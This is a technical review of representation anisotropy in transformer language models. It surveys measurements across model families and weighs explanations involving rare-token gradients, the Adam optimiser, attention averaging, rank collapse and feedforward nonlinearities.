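In an encoder, each token can attend to tokens on both sides. In a decoder, the type used in most current chat models, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. *The Shape of Learning* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2023) compared the two types on Wikipedia text, using the centred first-component share, which excludes drift. The encoders were BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT. The decoders included GPT-2, GPT-J, Falcon-7B, Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and OPT models from 125 million to 13 billion.

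In the decoders, the share was low at both ends of the model and highest in the middle layers. It varied less across layers in the encoders. GPT-2 can have its most uneven variance in the middle and its strongest drift at the end, so this pattern need not contradict the earlier results, where GPT-2's mean cosine was highest in the last layer and, in Timkey and van Schijndel's data, lowest in layer 8.

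A few unusual tokens may produce much of the bell shape. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) tracked the special token that marks the beginning of a text. Within the first few layers, its vector became 1,000 to 10,000 times longer, and at the same depth the variation among all the token vectors collapsed towards a single direction. The paper also proves that one vector much longer than the rest must create a dominant singular value.

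Such a token can greatly raise the first-component share while barely changing the mean cosine. Suppose that one token in 1,000 has a vector 100 times as long as the others, always pointing the same way, and that the other vectors are isotropic. The rare token then contributes about 10 times as much variance as all the other tokens combined, so the first-component share is about 91%. The mean cosine stays near zero, because only about one random pair in 500 includes the long vector. If Razzhigaev and colleagues' batches contained tokens like this, a high share in the middle layers would be weak evidence about the geometry of ordinary tokens.

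They also followed the curve through training, using saved versions of Bloom-3B and Pythia-2.8B. The first-component share grew and then levelled off, so most of the anisotropy in these models was learned.

Intrinsic dimension followed a different pattern. Razzhigaev and colleagues estimated it from the distances r_1 and r_2 between each vector and its two nearest neighbours. On a surface of dimension D, the number of points within a radius r grows in proportion to r^D, so the chance that r_2/r_1 exceeds some value μ is μ^(−D). The median ratio is 2 on a line but only 1.07 on a ten-dimensional surface, where the two neighbours are almost equally far away. Fitting this formula to the observed ratios gives an estimate of D.

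The estimated intrinsic dimension, averaged over layers, rose sharply early in training and later declined in six models (four sizes of Bloom, Pythia-2.8B and TinyLlama-1.1B). The turning point did not coincide with the warm-up period, when the learning rate increases. Razzhigaev and colleagues suggest that a model first spreads information across more dimensions and then compresses it into concepts. The curve fits that account, but they did not test it against alternatives. The estimate depends on distances between close neighbours, which a shared offset leaves unchanged, so the decline is not simply another sign of the cone.

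### Models of 2025 and 2026

The widest recent survey is *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, which covers 21 decoders from five families, with 125 million to 14 billion parameters. It compared 5,000 random pairs of hidden states per layer, drawn from text in ten languages. In BLOOM, OPT, Qwen3 and SmolLM3, the mean cosine similarity rose quickly after the input, stayed high through most of the model and fell sharply in the last two layers. It reached 0.99 or more in some layers of OPT and Qwen3. The paper reports a mean above 0.85 at mid-depth for every model, although it also reports a dip to 0.57 in the middle of XGLM-4.5B.

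For each model, the survey also counted how many principal components it takes to cover 98% of the variance in one layer, with a minimum count of 2:

| Model | Dimensions | Mean cosine | Components for 98% of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-560M | 1,024 | 0.86 | 20 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 4,096 | 0.95 | 2 |
| OPT-6.7B | 4,096 | 0.99 | 3,477 |
| XGLM-4.5B | 2,048 | 0.90 | 1,702 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4,096 | 0.99 | 2 |
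| SmolLM3-3B | 2,048 | 0.99 | 2 |

OPT-6.7B and Qwen3-8B have equally narrow cones and the same number of dimensions, but the variation around the mean fills most of the space in OPT-6.7B and is nearly confined to a plane in Qwen3-8B. A few tokens with extremely long vectors could produce the counts of 2, so these counts don't show that ordinary tokens in Qwen3 differ from one another along only two directions.

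The sharp fall in the last layers is not universal. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) reports that mean cosine in Llama models spiked in the second layer, settled through the middle and in most cases rose again towards the end. Contrary to the paper's hypothesis, a 1.3-billion-parameter Llama model in which tokens could attend in both directions had higher cosines in every layer than the ordinary version. Attending in both directions therefore doesn't necessarily make a model more isotropic.

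Anisotropy also varies with the language of the text. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* studied 30 languages in nine models from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 1 to 12 billion parameters. Languages with less training data tended to have higher mean cosines in the last layer. The rank correlation between the amount of training data and the mean cosine was −0.95 in Llama 3.1 8B but only −0.25 in Gemma 3 12B. Languages with less data also had less evenly distributed variance, as measured by IsoScore.

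The IsoScores come from only 5,000 vectors per layer, and small-sample bias makes the absolute scores too low. At the width of Qwen3 8B, even a perfectly isotropic set would score only about 0.55. This bias should affect all languages in the same model equally. A harder problem is that tokenizers often split text in languages with little data into short, frequently repeated pieces. Random pairs of vectors would then come from the same token more often, which could raise the mean cosine even if the cone were unchanged.

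Gemma 3 had high cosine similarities through most of its layers and a sharp drop in the last. The paper mentions two possible reasons but doesn't test them: Gemma normalises vectors both before and after each part of a block, and it has more vocabulary tokens to distinguish at the output.

Diera and colleagues measured three code models, StarEncoder, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and CodeLlama-7B. The models look much like ordinary language models, but their mean cosines of 0.74 to 0.98 compare whole programs, so they establish a narrow cone only for programs, not for individual tokens. If the tokens of a 100-token program differed independently, those two values would correspond to cosines of only 0.03 and 0.33 between single tokens. The true token cosines are probably higher, because tokens in the same program share content.

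Two other recent papers measured vectors for whole texts. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) found high cosines between unrelated questions in every model it tested, with values above 0.90 in several Qwen models. Encoders built for text search vary much more. Parupudi measured a mean cosine of 0.70 for E5-large and 0.31 for BGE-large, though both have 335 million parameters. Their IsoScores were nearly equal (0.118 and 0.124), so the two differ mainly in drift.

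### Which models remain unmeasured

These studies cover most of the well-known open families, from BERT and GPT-2 to Llama 3, Qwen3 and Gemma 3. Other work has found similar cones in speech models, image models and character-level text models. But the largest model in the surveys above has 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

None of the surveys includes a frontier model with closed weights. The measurements require hidden states, which outside researchers can't compute when a developer provides only the model's output. Closed models probably have a cone too, since it appears consistently across open families, but how narrow it is and where it peaks could easily differ, as they do between Llama and Gemma.

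## Does training to predict the next token create the cone?

Razzhigaev and colleagues found that most of the anisotropy in two language models developed during training. The best-developed explanation is that, in ordinary training, each prediction raises the probability of one token and lowers that of all the others, most tokens are rare, and the usual optimiser (the procedure that updates the model's weights) amplifies the updates for rare tokens. This accounts well for the drift of the output embeddings, but much less well for the hidden states in the middle layers.

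### How one prediction moves the output embeddings

Let h be the last hidden state and e_i the output embedding of token i. The token's logit is e_i·h, and the softmax turns the logits into probabilities p_i. If the correct next token is t, the standard training loss, called cross-entropy, is

L = −log p_t = −e_t·h + log Σ_j exp(e_j·h).

The embedding of any token other than the target appears only in the second term. Differentiating that term gives exp(e_i·h)/Σ_j exp(e_j·h), which is p_i, multiplied by h. The target also appears in the first term, which contributes −h. The gradients are therefore

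∂L/∂e_i = p_i h for i ≠ t, and ∂L/∂e_t = −(1 − p_t) h.

Training moves each embedding against its gradient, so the target's embedding moves towards h and all the others move away from it. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the first is correct. Plain gradient descent then moves their embeddings by 0.3h, −0.2h and −0.1h, times the learning rate.

A rare token is almost never the target, so it gets many small pushes and hardly any pulls. At the start of training, a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 gives each token a probability of about 0.00002. Over ten million predictions, a token that occurs only once would receive pushes totaling about 200 in weight and a single pull of about 1. This imbalance shrinks as the model learns how rare the token is. Until then, if the hidden states have a direction in common, the pushes add up and move all the rare tokens in the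 opposite direction.

### Rare tokens and representation degeneration

*Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models* (Gao, He and colleagues, 2019) was the first paper to attribute the cone to these pushes. In a transformer trained to translate English into German, almost all pairs of word embeddings had a positive cosine. By contrast, word2vec vectors and the class vectors of a handwritten-digit classifier were spread around the origin. An LSTM translation model, a recurrent network without self-attention, gave much the same result as the transformer.

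Gao and colleagues first consider a token that never occurs in the training text, and hold the rest of the model fixed. The loss keeps falling as the dot products of this token's embedding with the hidden states become more negative. If some direction has a negative dot product with every hidden state, the best embedding lies infinitely far along it. Such a direction exists exactly when the convex hull of the hidden states (the smallest convex region that contains them all) does not contain the origin. They also prove, under some smoothness conditions, that the best embedding for a sufficiently rare token is close to the best one for a token that never occurs. The embeddings of two rare tokens should therefore end up close to each other.

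They argue that layer normalisation makes the condition on the hull almost certain to hold. Before the learned gains g_k and offsets b_k are applied, the coordinates of each normalised vector add up to zero. Dividing each coordinate of the final vector by its gain and adding the results therefore gives Σ b_k/g_k, which is the same for every hidden state. Unless this sum is exactly zero, all the hidden states lie on a flat surface that does not pass through the origin.

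This argument is correct, but the common push could be tiny, because the surface may pass very close to the origin with the hidden states spread almost evenly around it. The argument also doesn't apply to RMSNorm, a popular alternative that neither subtracts the average coordinate nor adds an offset. Finally, the proofs hold the hidden states fixed, but in real training they change along with the embeddings.

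Gao and colleagues then added the average cosine between word embeddings to the loss, as a penalty. The transformer's BLEU score, a measure of translation quality, rose from 27.30 to 28.38. The penalty also helped an LSTM language model, whose perplexity fell from 65.8 to 64.1. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better.)

### A drifting cloud

*Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) builds on a 2021 reinterpretation called the common enemy effect. At each prediction, the embeddings of all tokens except the target move in the same direction, −h, where h is the hidden state. That direction changes from one prediction to the next, so the explanation doesn't require a single direction opposed to all hidden states. The embeddings drift together, which produces a cloud like the shifted set.

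BERT's vocabulary includes 994 placeholder tokens that never occurred in training, either as inputs or as targets, so training only pushed their output embeddings away from hidden states. If training mostly pushes the embeddings of rare tokens in the same way, they should resemble those of the placeholders, and they do. The average cosine similarity with the placeholders is 0.63 for a group of rare tokens and 0.27 for a group of very common ones.

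If the problem is drift, subtracting the mean embedding should fix it. In one version of BERT, the subtraction raises the partition-function score I of the embedding table from 0.39 to 0.98. In the smallest GPT-2, the score rises from 0.12 to 0.91. RoBERTa-large's score rises less, from 0.07 to 0.64.

The centred clouds may be less round than these scores suggest, because short vectors also raise the score. BERT's vectors have an average length of about 1.4. At that length, one direction could still hold almost 4% of the variance with a score of 0.98, nearly 30 times what it would hold if the variance were spread evenly.

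### What happens when rare tokens stop moving

In *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2021) tested the role of rare tokens directly. They trained a six-layer transformer on Wikipedia articles and divided its vocabulary into the most common 30% of tokens, the middle 50% and the rarest 20%. The embeddings of the rarest group separated from the rest first, and the other groups followed.

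They then trained the model again with the rare embeddings frozen at their starting values. The score I rose from 0.293 to 0.739 for the whole vocabulary. Part of this increase occurred because frozen random vectors stay isotropic. But the score of the common tokens, which were still training, also rose, from 0.426 to 0.840. Overall perplexity hardly changed (20.77 to 20.78), but perplexity on the rare tokens rose from 814 to 3,018.

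Yu and colleagues split the gradient on a rare token's embedding into three parts to find out which was responsible. One part pulls the embedding towards hidden states that precede the token itself, another pushes it away from those that precede more common tokens, and the third pushes it away from those that precede other rare tokens. Blocking only the pushes from other rare tokens barely changed the score, which was 0.317. Blocking the pushes from more common tokens made the embeddings more isotropic and cut perplexity on rare tokens by a factor of roughly ten.

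Their remedy, adaptive gradient gating, weakens these pushes more for tokens that have appeared less often in recent training. In a longer test, it raised I from 0.377 to 0.813, while overall perplexity stayed at 15.51. The number of different rare tokens in the model's generated text rose from 91 to 345, compared with 300 in human text.

Because the architecture stayed the same, these experiments are much better evidence than a comparison of finished models. They show that the gradients of rare tokens cause much of the anisotropy in this model's embedding table.

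### Why the optimiser matters

The pushes alone can't explain why the mean embedding drifts. In the three-token example, the moves were 0.3h, −0.2h and −0.1h, which add up to zero. This is true in general, because the probabilities add up to 1:

Σ_i ∂L/∂e_i = (Σ_i p_i − 1) h = 0.

Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) multiplies every gradient by the same learning rate, so it does not move the mean output embedding. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk show that this also holds for SGD with momentum, which adds a running average of past gradients. The embeddings of rare tokens can still move one way while those of common tokens move the other, which would stretch the cloud along a direction related to frequency without shifting its centre.

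Most language models train with a different optimiser, Adam. For each coordinate of each embedding, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of its square. The update is

Δe_i = −η m_i / (√v_i + ε),

where η is the learning rate and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk measured v_i during training and found it roughly proportional to the token's frequency, with a linear fit explaining 85% of the variation on average. Adam therefore multiplies the gradient of a token that is 10,000 times rarer by a factor about 100 times larger.

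The updates then no longer cancel. If the multipliers in the three-token example were 1, 2 and 5, the moves would be 0.3h, −0.4h and −0.5h, and the mean would move by −0.2h. Over many predictions whose hidden states share a direction, such moves add up to a steady drift.

Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk tested this explanation with Coupled Adam, which replaces each token's v_i with the average over the vocabulary. All tokens then have the same multiplier in a given coordinate, so their updates cancel again. The rest of the model trains with ordinary Adam. Each pair in the table lists the figure for ordinary Adam first and Coupled Adam second.

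| Parameters | Training tokens | Score I | Mean-norm ratio | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 5 billion | 0.31 → 0.94 | 0.67 → 0.01 | 3.14 → 3.12 |
| 125 million | 20 billion | 0.10 → 0.83 | 0.82 → 0.03 | 3.03 → 2.97 |
| 760 million | 20 billion | 0.28 → 0.94 | 0.73 → 0.01 | 2.68 → 2.65 |
| 1.3 billion | 26 billion | 0.50 → 0.96 | 0.45 → 0.03 | 2.433 → 2.448 |
| 2.6 billion | 210 billion | 0.34 → 0.65 | 0.41 → 0.14 | 2.131 → 2.129 |

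Under ordinary Adam, the drift of the 125-million-parameter model grew with the amount of training, as expected from a persistent push. Coupled Adam nearly eliminated the drift. It also raised the average correlation between embedding cosines and human ratings of word similarity from 0.05 to 0.57 in the smallest model after 20 billion tokens.

Coupled Adam had little effect on prediction. It slightly worsened the loss of the two largest models when they trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, and very slightly improved it when they trained on four times as much text. These larger runs were not repeated, so loss differences of 0.001 or 0.002 may be due to chance.

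A second test used SGD with momentum for the embeddings of the 125-million-parameter model, at 300 to 400 times the usual learning rate. The mean-norm ratio stayed at 0.02 or below. After 20 billion tokens, the loss was 3.00, compared with 3.03 for ordinary Adam and 2.97 for Coupled Adam. This part of anisotropy is common but avoidable, because a model can predict just as well without the drift in its embedding table.

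The mean-norm ratio is the more reliable measure in these experiments. In one variant, Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk made the embedding updates about six times larger. The score I fell to 0.01, which suggests extreme anisotropy, but the mean-norm ratio was only 0.06. The vectors had become very long, which lowers I by itself.

Some drift remains in the largest model trained with Coupled Adam. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk suspect weight tying, because a tied table also receives gradients from the input layer, and these don't have to cancel. As support, they cite the large Pythia models, which keep the input and output tables separate. Machina and Mercer use the same models to argue against theories of this kind. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk did not test whether weight tying causes the remaining drift.

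### Adam and outlier dimensions

Adam may also explain why the cones that Timkey and van Schijndel found lie so close to a few coordinate axes. SGD treats all directions alike, so if we rotate a network's parameter space, train the network and undo the rotation, we get the same model as we would without rotating. With Adam we get a different model, because Adam rescales each coordinate separately.

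Caples and Neuhaus tested whether this difference produces outlier dimensions in the residual stream, as researchers at Anthropic had suspected. They trained a transformer with 12 million parameters on simple children's stories, once with Adam and once with SGD with momentum. They measured excess kurtosis, which is 0 for normally distributed values and large when a few values are extreme. It rose above 100 under Adam and stayed near 0 under SGD. SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss, so the experiment was practical only with a tiny model.

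Adam alone is not enough to produce extreme outliers. In *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, He, Noci and colleagues (2024) trained transformers with AdamW, a common version of Adam. Outlier dimensions appeared with every kind of normalisation they tried, including one without learned gains, so the gains can't be the only cause. But when they removed the usual normalisation layers and stabilised training by other means, kurtosis in a model with 1.2 billion parameters was up to 10,000 times lower, and perplexity was 13.9 either way. Switching to SOAP, an optimiser that doesn't restrict its rescaling to individual coordinates, also reduced the outliers, without slowing training.

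Their analysis also connects outlier dimensions with cosine similarity. Let K be the kurtosis of the typical sizes of the d coordinates, which is 1 if all are equally large and d if one coordinate dominates completely. For hidden states of equal length, their result implies that

average of cos² ≥ K/d.

With 768 dimensions and a K of 384, the average squared cosine is at least 0.5. Large outliers force many pairs of vectors to point in similar or opposite directions. Vectors can also point in similar directions without large outliers, by forming a narrow cone around a diagonal line, and K is then close to 1. Caples and Neuhaus showed that SGD removed the outlier dimensions, but their model could still have had a cone that wasn't aligned with the axes.

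### Gradients that follow existing variation

Bernas and colleagues propose a mechanism that could operate in any layer. They first measure how far each token's input embedding is from its average across checkpoints (saved versions of the model during training). In the Pythia and SmolLM2 models, this distance was smaller for common tokens, with a correlation of about −0.5 between distance and log frequency. The Adam optimizer's larger multipliers for rare tokens might produce the same pattern, so this correlation doesn't show that language itself is responsible.

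The theory treats the vectors near a token's typical position as points on a thin curved sheet. Moving a vector a small distance t along the sheet also moves it off the plane tangent to the sheet at the starting point, by an amount proportional to t². For example, a point that moves 0.1 along a circle of radius 1 ends up about 0.005 from the tangent line, or 1/20 of the distance it moved. Halving t halves this ratio.

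The gradient of a layer's weights is a sum of terms, each of which multiplies a gradient at the layer's output by the input vector. If the inputs vary mainly along the plane, so does the gradient. Common tokens have the smallest displacements and supply much of the training signal, so they should bias the layer most strongly toward these directions. After each update the layer responds more to these directions, which strengthens the next gradient along them. Attention scores depend on products of two vectors, so they should also be more sensitive to the main directions.

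The mathematics has a gap because Bernas and colleagues derive only upper limits on the gradient, of order t for the part along the plane and order t² for the rest. The ratio of these limits doesn't determine the ratio of the actual gradients, since the contributions along the plane could cancel. They acknowledge that the theory applies only to small displacements and early training. Because it subtracts the typical vector first, it explains uneven variance but not drift.

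They tested the theory on ten models with up to 1.7 billion parameters. For each model, they chose 24 tokens of varying frequency and used hidden states from early training to find the 4 to 12 directions in which each token's hidden states varied most. They then computed gradients on new contexts and compared the gradient's squared size per direction within the subspace spanned by those directions to its squared size per direction in the same number of directions outside it.

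The gradient was usually far stronger inside. In the first layer of ModernCamemBERT, the ratio rose from 225 early in training to 419 late, but in most models the effect weakened during training. For the last layer of the smaller EuroBERT model, the ratio fell from 18.6 to 1.66, and the late result was not statistically significant (p = 0.17). Both EuroBERT models also had weak or no correlation between frequency and variation. Bernas and colleagues suggest this is because EuroBERT's training data balance languages more evenly and its training hides half the tokens. But these models differ from the decoders in several ways, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

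Many of the p-values were about 0.048, the lowest value the test could give. The test ranked each result against 20 random subspaces, so a result that beat all of them got p = 1/21. Being close to the usual threshold of 0.05 therefore doesn't mean that an effect was weak. The test would need more random subspaces to distinguish a modest effect from an overwhelming one.

A more serious problem is that the comparison almost guarantees high ratios. The gradient contains the input vectors as a factor, so it tends to be large in the directions where the inputs vary most. If 12 of 768 directions held 90% of the variance, the ratio would average about 570 even if the gradients at the layer's output were random. Using new contexts and later checkpoints does show that the main directions persist, but not that the gradients created them.

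A second test measured how much more isotropic the gradient became after the researchers removed the chosen subspace. The increase was usually larger than when they removed a different subspace of the same size. But the test did not measure whether the hidden states became more isotropic. Testing the proposed cause would require retraining a model on text with more even token frequencies and checking whether its hidden states became more isotropic. For now, the theory is a plausible account of how existing unevenness could sustain itself.

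### From output embeddings to hidden states

The case for rare tokens and Adam is strong for the output embeddings, but it doesn't carry over automatically to the hidden states. The gradient that the output layer sends back to the last hidden state is

∂L/∂h = Σ_i p_i e_i − e_t.

If every embedding contains the same offset μ, the first term adds μ, because the probabilities sum to 1, and the second subtracts it, so the offset has no effect on the gradient. It doesn't affect the predictions either, because it adds the same amount, μ·h, to every logit. A shared drift in the output embeddings therefore can't directly move the hidden states.

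With weight tying, the same offset is part of every input embedding, so the drift can enter the residual stream at the input. This could explain part of the cone in GPT-2, whose mean cosine was already high at the input, but not the cone in XLNet, whose mean cosine there was close to 0.

Token frequency is another possible cause of the cone. Some tokens are more likely than others in almost any context, and many models have no separate term in the output layer to represent this. The simplest substitute is a component shared by all last hidden states that has a larger dot product with the embeddings of common tokens. Training to predict the next token would then favour a drift in the hidden states themselves. But this component is needed only at the output, and the offset in the final layer normalisation can supply it without any drift in the residual stream. Mean cosine also falls sharply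 just before the output in BLOOM, OPT, Qwen3 and SmolLM3, whereas this explanation would suggest a rise.

Rare tokens also can't fully explain the cone, because *Is Anisotropy Inherent to Transformers?* (2023) reports even higher anisotropy in models that read and predict only characters or bytes.

The optimiser could still affect the middle layers, because Adam updates the weights there too. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk measured only the geometry of the embedding table, and Caples and Neuhaus measured only kurtosis. Neither pair reported the mean cosine of hidden states at each layer, which would show whether changing the optimiser also removes the cone inside the model.

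## Does self-attention create the cone by itself?

Self-attention adds a weighted average over tokens to each token's vector. Averaging keeps what the tokens have in common and cancels much of what distinguishes them, so attention can turn a slight drift into a narrow cone. Vectors in transformers do tend to be more similar and less evenly spread than those in comparable language models without attention. But attention is unlikely to be the only cause, because feedforward layers can produce a cone without it and some trained networks with attention have no cone.

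### How averaging strengthens a shared offset

Suppose again that each token's vector is the sum of a shared part c and a random individual part e_i. If r is the squared length of c divided by the typical squared length of an individual part, the mean cosine is r/(1 + r).

Now apply an attention layer that gives every token the same weight. The average over n tokens is c plus the average of the individual parts, which has only 1/n of the squared length of a single part. With hundreds of tokens, the average is therefore almost exactly c. The layer multiplies it by a value matrix W, here a random matrix that preserves lengths, and adds the result to every token's vector:

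new vector of token i ≈ (c + Wc) + e_i.

In high dimensions, Wc is nearly perpendicular to c, so the squared length of the shared part doubles. The individual part does not change, so r doubles too. Five such layers turn a barely visible offset into a clear cone without any feedforward layers, as the first two rows of the table show.

| Layers applied | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
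| r | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 1.60 | 3.20 |
| Mean cosine | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| r, with normalisation | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 1.49 |
| Mean cosine, with normalisation | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

The last two rows add normalisation, which most current models apply to each vector before attention. This limits the size of the update. If normalisation gives every vector the length of an individual part, r grows more slowly, but the mean cosine still reaches 0.60.

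Attention is also rarely uniform. If each token attends equally to a different set of k tokens, the average keeps 1/k of the individual squared length. With k = 4, r grows by a factor of 1.6 per layer instead of 2. With k = 1, attention only copies vectors from one token to another, and r stays the same. But sharp attention doesn't prevent a cone if all tokens attend to the same token, because they all receive the same vector.

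The effect also depends on the size of the weights. BERT's weights are initialized randomly with a standard deviation of 0.02. At a width of 768, multiplying a vector by one such matrix preserves on average 768 × 0.02² = 31% of its squared length, and multiplying by both the value and output matrices preserves about 9%. In an untrained BERT, uniform attention would therefore raise r by about 9% per layer, and doubling r would take almost eight layers. Training can strengthen this effect or reverse it. For example, a value matrix that maps c to −c would cancel the shared part in a single step.

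Attention averages only over tokens in the same text. Suppose half of the shared squared length comes from an offset common to all texts and half from the text's own topic. Both halves double at every layer. After five layers without normalisation, two tokens from the same text have a cosine of 0.76, compared with 0.38 for two tokens from different texts.

A self-attention layer without bias terms (learned constants added to the queries, keys, values or output) can't create an offset common to all texts if its inputs are spread symmetrically around the origin. Hoang, Do and colleagues (2025) prove in *A Comparative Analysis of Contextual Representation Flow in State-Space and Transformer Architectures* that flipping the sign of every input vector flips the sign of the layer's output. Each attention score stays the same, because it is the product of a query and a key and both change sign,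 but the values also change sign, so the output flips. The outputs for symmetric inputs therefore average to zero.

Real inputs are not symmetric. Common tokens such as "the" recur in every text and pull the average away from the origin, and rare-token drift can do the same in models that tie their input and output embeddings. Attention can then amplify this offset.

### Rank collapse

In *Attention is not all you need*, Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) studied attention without the feedforward layers and residual connections that counteract it. Residual connections carry each token's old vector past a layer, so that the layer only adds to it. Without them, each layer replaces every vector with an average.

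Let R be the matrix that remains after subtracting from every token's vector the single vector that fits them all best. Its size, ‖R‖, measures how much the tokens differ. For a layer with one head, Dong and colleagues proved that

‖R_after‖ ≤ C ‖R_before‖³,

where C depends on the query, key and value matrices. If C is 1 and the differences start at 0.5, they are at most 0.125 after one layer, 0.002 after two and 0.000000007 after three. All tokens end up with practically the same vector. The matrix of hidden states then has rank 1, meaning that all its rows lie along one line, and this outcome is called rank collapse.

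The cube appears because the attention weights depend on the tokens. Averaging with fixed weights would shrink the differences by only a roughly constant factor per layer. Adding the same amount to every key's score doesn't change the softmax output, so the weights of two tokens differ only through the product of a difference between queries and a difference between keys. When the tokens are already similar, this product is tiny and all tokens use almost the same weights. The layer then multiplies these tiny differences in weights by small differences in values, which supplies the third factor.

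The theorem guarantees collapse only if the initial differences and C are small enough. In tests on 32 Wikipedia excerpts of 128 tokens each, Dong and colleagues found rapid collapse in BERT, ALBERT and XLNet without residual connections, both before and after training.

Residual connections counteract the collapse. With them, a network's output is a sum over many paths, each of which passes through an attention head or bypasses it at every layer. One path bypasses all the layers and delivers the input unchanged. Dong and colleagues proved only that some weights prevent the differences from shrinking, and their example sets every value matrix to zero. *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* (2026) makes a stronger case that residual connections generically prevent collapse, although it cites a preprint that gives conditions under which residual connections alone are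 not enough.

Preventing rank collapse doesn't prevent a cone, though. In the averaging example, residual connections preserve every individual part, yet the mean cosine rises to 0.76 because the shared part outgrows them. Rank collapse also concerns tokens within one text, and different texts could collapse to vectors pointing in unrelated directions. So the theorem is good evidence that attention makes tokens in the same context more alike, but it doesn't explain a cone common to all texts.

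Feedforward layers can slow the collapse by stretching the differences between tokens. In Dong and colleagues' bound, C grows with how much a layer can stretch them. The feedforward layers did not visibly help when residual connections were removed from trained models, but they were receiving inputs unlike any they had trained on. Dong and colleagues expect them to help after retraining.

The effect of layer normalisation is disputed. Dong and colleagues argued that it plays no role, because rescaling can't increase the rank of a matrix. *Linear Algebra Foundations of Efficient Attention* (2026) describes later work that refutes this and shows that attention with layer normalisation can settle at any rank from 1 to the maximum. It also reports that attention restricted to nearby or selected tokens collapses more slowly. *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* maintains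 that normalisation's protective effect in feedforward networks does not carry over to attention. These positions may be compatible, because a normalisation step can't raise the rank by itself, but it changes the vectors that the next layer receives, which can change the rank at which a deep stack settles.

A trained transformer can't be close to full collapse. When all tokens have the same representation, changing the queries doesn't change the output, so the gradient for the query matrix vanishes and the layer stops learning which tokens to attend to.

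### Cones in untrained networks

If the architecture favours a cone, the cone should appear before training. To test an untrained BERT block, Godey and colleagues drew 16 sequences of 512 tokens from a random embedding table and added the same vector to every token. Similarity rose slightly from input to output at every length of the added vector, as the averaging argument predicts for weights this small.

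They also found that, at one length of the added vector, inputs and outputs had the same norm, close to that of a trained BERT's hidden states. They suggest that representations stabilise near this point. A simpler explanation is that an untrained BERT block ends with layer normalisation, which gives every output a norm of √768, or about 28, so the input norm must match it at some point as the added vector grows.

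Hoang and colleagues found a much larger effect in GPT-Neo, a decoder with 2.7 billion parameters. They compared tokens within 2,000-token contexts containing either several documents and a question or lists of random identifiers. With random weights, the average cosine similarity between tokens was between about 0.75 and 1 in every layer, much as in the trained model. In an untrained Mamba2 model of the same size, it was between 0 and 0.25. They conclude that the similarity of tokens is built into transformers but learned in state-space models.

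Part of the gap between BERT and GPT-Neo may come from the size of the random weights. Hoang and colleagues tried several initialization schemes, including Xavier, under which square matrices preserve a vector's squared length on average, and He, under which they double it. With weights this large, attention contributes far more than it does in an untrained BERT. Their result concerns tokens from the same context, where averaging has its full effect, so it doesn't show that tokens from different texts form a cone.

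*Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) compares different texts and finds that their last tokens become more alike as they pass through an untrained transformer. Some of its tests replace the token embeddings with random vectors drawn symmetrically around zero. Attention without bias terms can't create a shared direction from such inputs, so any similarity between texts in those tests would have to come from another component, most plausibly the feedforward layers.

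Feedforward layers can create a cone without attention. In *Mind the Gap*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) passed random 512-dimensional vectors through small untrained networks. They found little sign of a cone unless the networks had a nonlinear function between layers, in which case the mean cosine rose quickly with depth. It reached 0.99 after two layers that used the sigmoid function, whose outputs all lie between 0 and 1. They also proved that, with high probability, a wide random layer followed by ReLU raises the cosine between two vectors of similar length, unless they already point in nearly the same direction.

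ReLU makes unrelated vectors more similar because it replaces negative numbers with zero. Two unrelated vectors with positive and negative coordinates have a cosine near 0, since the positive and negative terms of their dot product mostly cancel. After ReLU, no term is negative, so none cancel, and the expected cosine for normally distributed coordinates rises to 1/π, or about 0.32. Because ReLU treats positive and negative inputs differently, it can produce a drift from symmetric inputs, which attention without bias terms can't do.

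The second matrix in a transformer's feedforward layer can point this drift in a new direction at each layer. *Transforming Rank* (2026) finds that this keeps the representation from collapsing onto one direction. But each layer still adds its own offset to every token, and these offsets can produce a cone even when they point in different directions. The parts that differ between tokens usually grow too, which limits how narrow the cone becomes.

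Liang and colleagues also found a very narrow cone in an untrained ResNet, a convolutional image network without attention. The mean cosine between its final outputs for different images was 0.99, compared with 0.56 in a trained ResNet. Training widened the cone, so a model's initial cone doesn't determine how narrow its cone will be after training. Random noise as input also produced a cone, so one can form without word frequencies or any other property of real data.

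### Text, speech and images

Godey and colleagues surveyed trained models to see whether the cone depends on rare tokens, or even on language. They first tested five text models that build their representations from characters or bytes: CharacterBERT, two versions of CANINE, MANTa-LM and ByT5. All five had a high mean cosine in at least one layer, and the cosines in ByT5's decoder were extremely high.

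This weakens the rare-token explanation but doesn't rule it out. ByT5 still predicts each byte with a softmax, some bytes are far more common than others, and 13 of the 256 possible values never occur in valid UTF-8 text.

The speech models wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and Whisper had a mean cosine of at least 0.2 in every layer. Among the image transformers, BEiT and DeiT had high values in some layers, but ViT had low values in all of its layers, and MiT, the encoder of the segmentation model SegFormer, appeared isotropic.

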